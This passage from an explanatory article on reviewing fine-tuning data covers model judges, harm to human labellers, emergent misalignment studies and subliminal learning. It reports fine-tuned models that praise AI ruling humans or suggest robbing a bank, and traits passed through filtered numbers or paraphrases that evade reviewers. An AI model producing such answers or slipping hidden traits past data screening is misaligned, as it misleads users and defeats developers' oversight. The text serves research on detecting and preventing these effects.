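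The main advantage of model judges is their low cost. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare the toxicity of the two responses in each of about 378,000 pairs, which cost $500. At two minutes per pair, human reviewers would have needed 12,600 hours.

It is harder to say whether people or models judge better, because most of these experiments compare filters with each other, not with people reading the same examples under the same criteria. Human labels are also an uncertain standard. When two people reviewed training pairs flagged by the method in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), their agreement (kappa) was only 0.57. A model judge may also share the teacher's faults, as noted earlier. A sensible check is to have people read a random sample of the examples that the software passed, since any bad examples it missed will be among those it passed.

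### Harm to the readers

Reading toxic text can harm people's mental health. In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama had labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and murder so that OpenAI could train a toxicity detector. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. They were entitled to see counsellors, but said the sessions were rare and unhelpful. That July, former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions and regulate this kind of work.

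Someone who reviews a random sample of ordinary demonstrations would see little of this. Targeted review gives the worst examples in the dataset to a few people, and their exposure becomes more concentrated as the filter becomes more efficient.

Common proposals for protecting reviewers include describing the material honestly before people accept the job, letting them skip examples without losing pay, limiting the hours they spend on disturbing text, and providing counselling during paid time. Software can also reduce exposure by removing the clear cases, so that people read only the uncertain ones. Summaries can sometimes replace the text, as when Goodfire published short descriptions of its most explicit training examples.

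### Bad code and broad effects

Even careful reviewers may not realise how much harm a fault in the data can do. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote programs with security holes and didn't mention them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some answers praised the idea of AI ruling over humans, and others gave dangerous advice.

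*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that two control datasets did not have this effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the prompt had asked for, for example to teach a class about security. Whether the data was harmful therefore depended on the prompt as well as the program, and a reviewer who read only the completions could not have told the harmful dataset from the educational one.

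Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. For example, after training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The subtly wrong answers, which are harder for reviewers to spot, had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

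The researchers then mixed correct and incorrect examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. If a quarter of a dataset is bad, a random sample of 20 has a 99.7% chance of including at least one bad example. A reviewer can therefore find this kind of data by reading a small sample, but needs to know enough about medicine or security to see the errors, because someone checking only for offensive language could miss them all.

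Many of the audits above found error rates over 25%. One likely reason emergent misalignment isn't more common despite this is that the errors in the emergent misalignment experiments were deliberate and followed a consistent pattern. When the OpenAI researchers used ordinary human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

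Later replications confirm the effect and show how much it varies:

- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8% of cases after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice.
- *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) gives a rate above 40% for OLMo 3 7B after training on wrong advice. Before fine-tuning, over 95% of its answers were aligned.
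- In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), insecure code had the effect only in coding versions of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.
- In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each training set was ordinary chat. Only one of six models became noticeably misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

The effect is also easy to reverse, at least in the form researchers have produced so far. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%.

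### A preference hidden in numbers

An expert could have found the faults in the insecure code. Subliminal learning is a stronger objection to manual review, because there may be nothing in the text to find. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated it as follows:

1. They told a teacher model that it loved owls.
2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removed every completion that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers.
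4. A student that started from the same model as the teacher trained on the rest.
5. The researchers asked the student for its favourite animal.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with negative associations, such as 666. The filtering removed 23–38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). Cloud and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a small training step on any of a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards that teacher. The student can therefore pick up traits unrelated to the training task.

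Gisler and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects, and trained a second copy on 10,000 of the paraphrases. A model judge discarded any that changed the original meaning. Compared with training on a neutral model's paraphrases, this raised the second copy's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1. Its preference for elephants and wolves rose by less than three points each, and the result for owls was not significant.

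The researchers then used sentences that insulted the animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. Preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and preference for eagles by 12.8. Someone reading this data would expect it to have the opposite effect, if any. When the researchers manually checked examples that a second judge had flagged, they found only seven dolphin paraphrases that softened or reversed the insult, or 0.3% of those accepted.

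van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with three small open models and added other preferences. In the most extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% after training on neutral numbers. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from neutral ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50, and a human reader would hardly do better.

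But the effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Some preferences moved in the opposite direction. Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teacher models with a preference for those animals.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also found that the effect depended on the size of the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model, and that it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. The system message mattered too. One Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system message as the training, and in 12.9% when the test had no system message. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can say whether the same explanation covers the GPT experiments.

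Subliminal learning therefore seems to be real but unreliable. It matters most when a model trains on the outputs of another version of itself, which is common. The evidence is mixed for unrelated models. The effect may also outlast one round of training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* describes chains in which each student becomes the next teacher. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones.

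### Screening by internal activity

A model's response to a text might reveal problems that a reviewer would miss by reading it. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a method at Anthropic for detecting traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the first part of the method. The model answers questions under two opposite prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that suppresses it. A judge keeps the answers that clearly follow their prompt. The model's internal activity is then averaged over each group of answers. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector, v, a direction that represents the trait.

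To screen a demonstration, the software compares the model's activity on the training completion with its activity on its own answer to the same prompt:

score = (h_training − h_own) · v / |v|

Here h is the average activity over a completion. A high score means the demonstration shows more of the trait than the model would have shown by itself, so training on it is likely to strengthen the trait. According to VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic*, the method caught some examples that a model judge had missed and that weren't obviously bad to a person.

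*DataShield* (2026) builds on this work with a similar score for how far an example pushes a model towards complying with unsafe requests. Another method that builds on it, also called *DataShield* (2026), reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, according to two judge models.

Goodfire used this kind of score to trace a problem in OLMo 2 7B. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the model had begun to comply with harmful requests that also specified a format, such as a request for a false rumour in under 50 words. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs, about 8% of the set, and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. This did better than the GPT-5-mini judge and cost about $30 in computing once the vector was ready. In many of these pairs, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused, so a person reading them would have seen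 the problem, and internal activity was mainly useful for finding them.

It is less clear how well such methods detect harm that people cannot see by reading the data. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on four datasets that appeared harmless but shifted a model's preferences. Human annotators and language models had already screened the data, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything. The researchers took a model that had not been trained on these datasets, averaged its activity over each one, and added the result to its activity while it answered questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

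| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction in three of four cases, but greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan. The predictions also look better than they would in practice, because the researchers tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can't know which strength is best. Like persona vectors, the method needs a trait to test for, and a developer may not think to ask about New York.

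### What reading can secure

Manual review can find errors, poor answers and toxic text that a competent person would recognise, and reviewing a random sample can put a limit on how common these faults are. Reading the examples can also show why a fault occurs, which a score can't. Reading everything is a reasonable precaution for a dataset of a few thousand examples. For a larger dataset, people should read a random sample and any examples that software flags as suspicious.

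Even thorough manual review cannot guarantee how a model will behave after training. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each example and testing that model for unwanted traits. Such a test would immediately reveal a teacher model's preference for owls, even though the numbers it generates look random. Developers can also choose a teacher from a different model family than the student's, but they then lose the advantages of a closely related teacher.

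The trained model needs testing too, on subjects that the demonstrations don't cover. Ordinary tests can miss an early problem. In the OpenAI experiments, an internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the rate of misaligned answers was still zero.
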